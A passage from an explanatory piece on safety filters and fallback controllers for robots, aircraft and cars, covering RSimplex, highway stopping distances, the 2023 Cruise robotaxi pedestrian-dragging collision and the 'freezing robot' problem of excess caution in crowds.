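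A filter designed for the worst case brakes early even on dry roads. RSimplex has a similar drawback. According to Wang and colleagues, requiring very close compensation can make its envelope small or even empty.

Developers of practical robots often also rely on a physical margin. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a learned barrier function whose guarantee holds only if the surroundings are stationary, the model is accurate and the state is fully known. In tests on a ground robot, the barrier value briefly became negative, meaning the robot had left its calculated safe set. It did not hit anything, because the designers had left extra space around the obstacles, and the filter brought the value back above zero.

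### Machines that cannot simply stop

A ground robot has the easiest fallback. If nothing around it moves, it can stand still indefinitely without hitting anything. An aeroplane has to keep moving. Auto GCAS can pull an F-16 away from the ground, but somebody still has to fly and land it afterwards. An autonomous aircraft could circle in clear air, but only until it runs out of fuel, so a complete fallback has to include a landing that begins while enough fuel remains.

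A car can stop, but stopping on a motorway may be dangerous. A driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If a bend hides a stationary car until the driver is 100 m away, the driver will hit it at about 15 m/s (56 km/h).

Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer but much more complicated. Braking to a stop from 30 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 15 s and 225 m. During that time the car may have to find a gap in another lane, follow the road markings and check that the shoulder is clear. The backup controller then needs much of the perception and planning that made the primary controller hard to verify.

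Designers can reduce this problem by letting the primary controller drive only where a simple fallback is available. For example, they might keep the car in the lane next to the shoulder, or avoid roads that have no shoulder. They can also provide several fallbacks. In an extended version of RSimplex, each of several backup controllers has its own envelope, and the primary controller may operate anywhere inside at least one of these envelopes. The filter must then choose the right fallback, and a wrong choice can do more harm than the original danger.

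### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their findings into one timeline:

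| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The software predicts paths for the pedestrian and a car in the next lane that could lead to a collision, but does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 s | The other car, with a human driver, hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
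| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her with it |
| 5.8 s | A spinning wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h, and she was seriously injured. Koopman reports that, according to Exponent's analysis, the taxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. But when Cruise released the findings, it wrote that the taxi had "unavoidably" struck her.

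A fallback caused the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined whether the taxi pulled over or stayed put, based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. Pulling over after a side impact would clear the road for other traffic, but after this collision the taxi should have stayed where it was. Cruise also reported that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

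The collision shows how a fallback can depend on the same information that has just turned out to be wrong. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and it then needed her location to choose a safe response. The subsystem was not necessarily a separate, verified filter, so the collision does not show that a proof failed. But a filter that simulated the pull-over in advance would also have approved it if its model of the scene did not include her.

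A check that did not require recognizing a person limited the harm. The software stopped the taxi because its movement no longer matched its commands, a mismatch much like the one RSimplex checks for. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its vehicles clear the road quickly.

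Cruise recalled the software in all 950 affected vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 37 to 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without such a collision revealing the fault.

### Too much caution in a crowd

Designers can respond to uncertain sensors, models and fallbacks by adding margins, but in a crowd the margins soon fill all the available space. A robot half a metre wide, passing midway between two people standing 3 m apart, has 1.25 m of room on each side, which a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover in 0.8 s. If the filter has to guarantee two seconds without contact, it must keep the robot 3.2 m away from each person, so the robot can't pass between them. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot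 problem*. Hsu and colleagues mention early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and took the exit instead.

Even keeping a robot still cannot guarantee that nobody will touch it, because someone may walk into it. Designers therefore have to write a less demanding rule, such as one that permits contact when the robot is stationary.

The robot can move more freely if the filter assumes that people will usually make way, as they do for one another, but a person looking at a phone may not. A stricter filter protects against some of these wrong predictions but restricts the robot more. In Hu's simulation, raising the filter's safety threshold increased the certified rate from 97.34% to 98.7% but allowed the vehicle to operate in a smaller set of situations.

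Unnecessary braking can also injure people. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet because the vehicles might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or another vehicle approached from behind, which increased the chance of a collision. For fighter jets, researchers could judge whether an automatic intervention was a nuisance by how late a competent pilot would still pull up. People in a crowd share no such standard, since a distance that one pedestrian finds comfortable may alarm another.

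A light, padded robot can avoid freezing by moving so slowly that contact does not hurt anyone. Its designers can then drop the rule against contact and let it edge forwards until people step aside. A car can cause serious injuries at little more than walking pace, so its filter has to make it wait.
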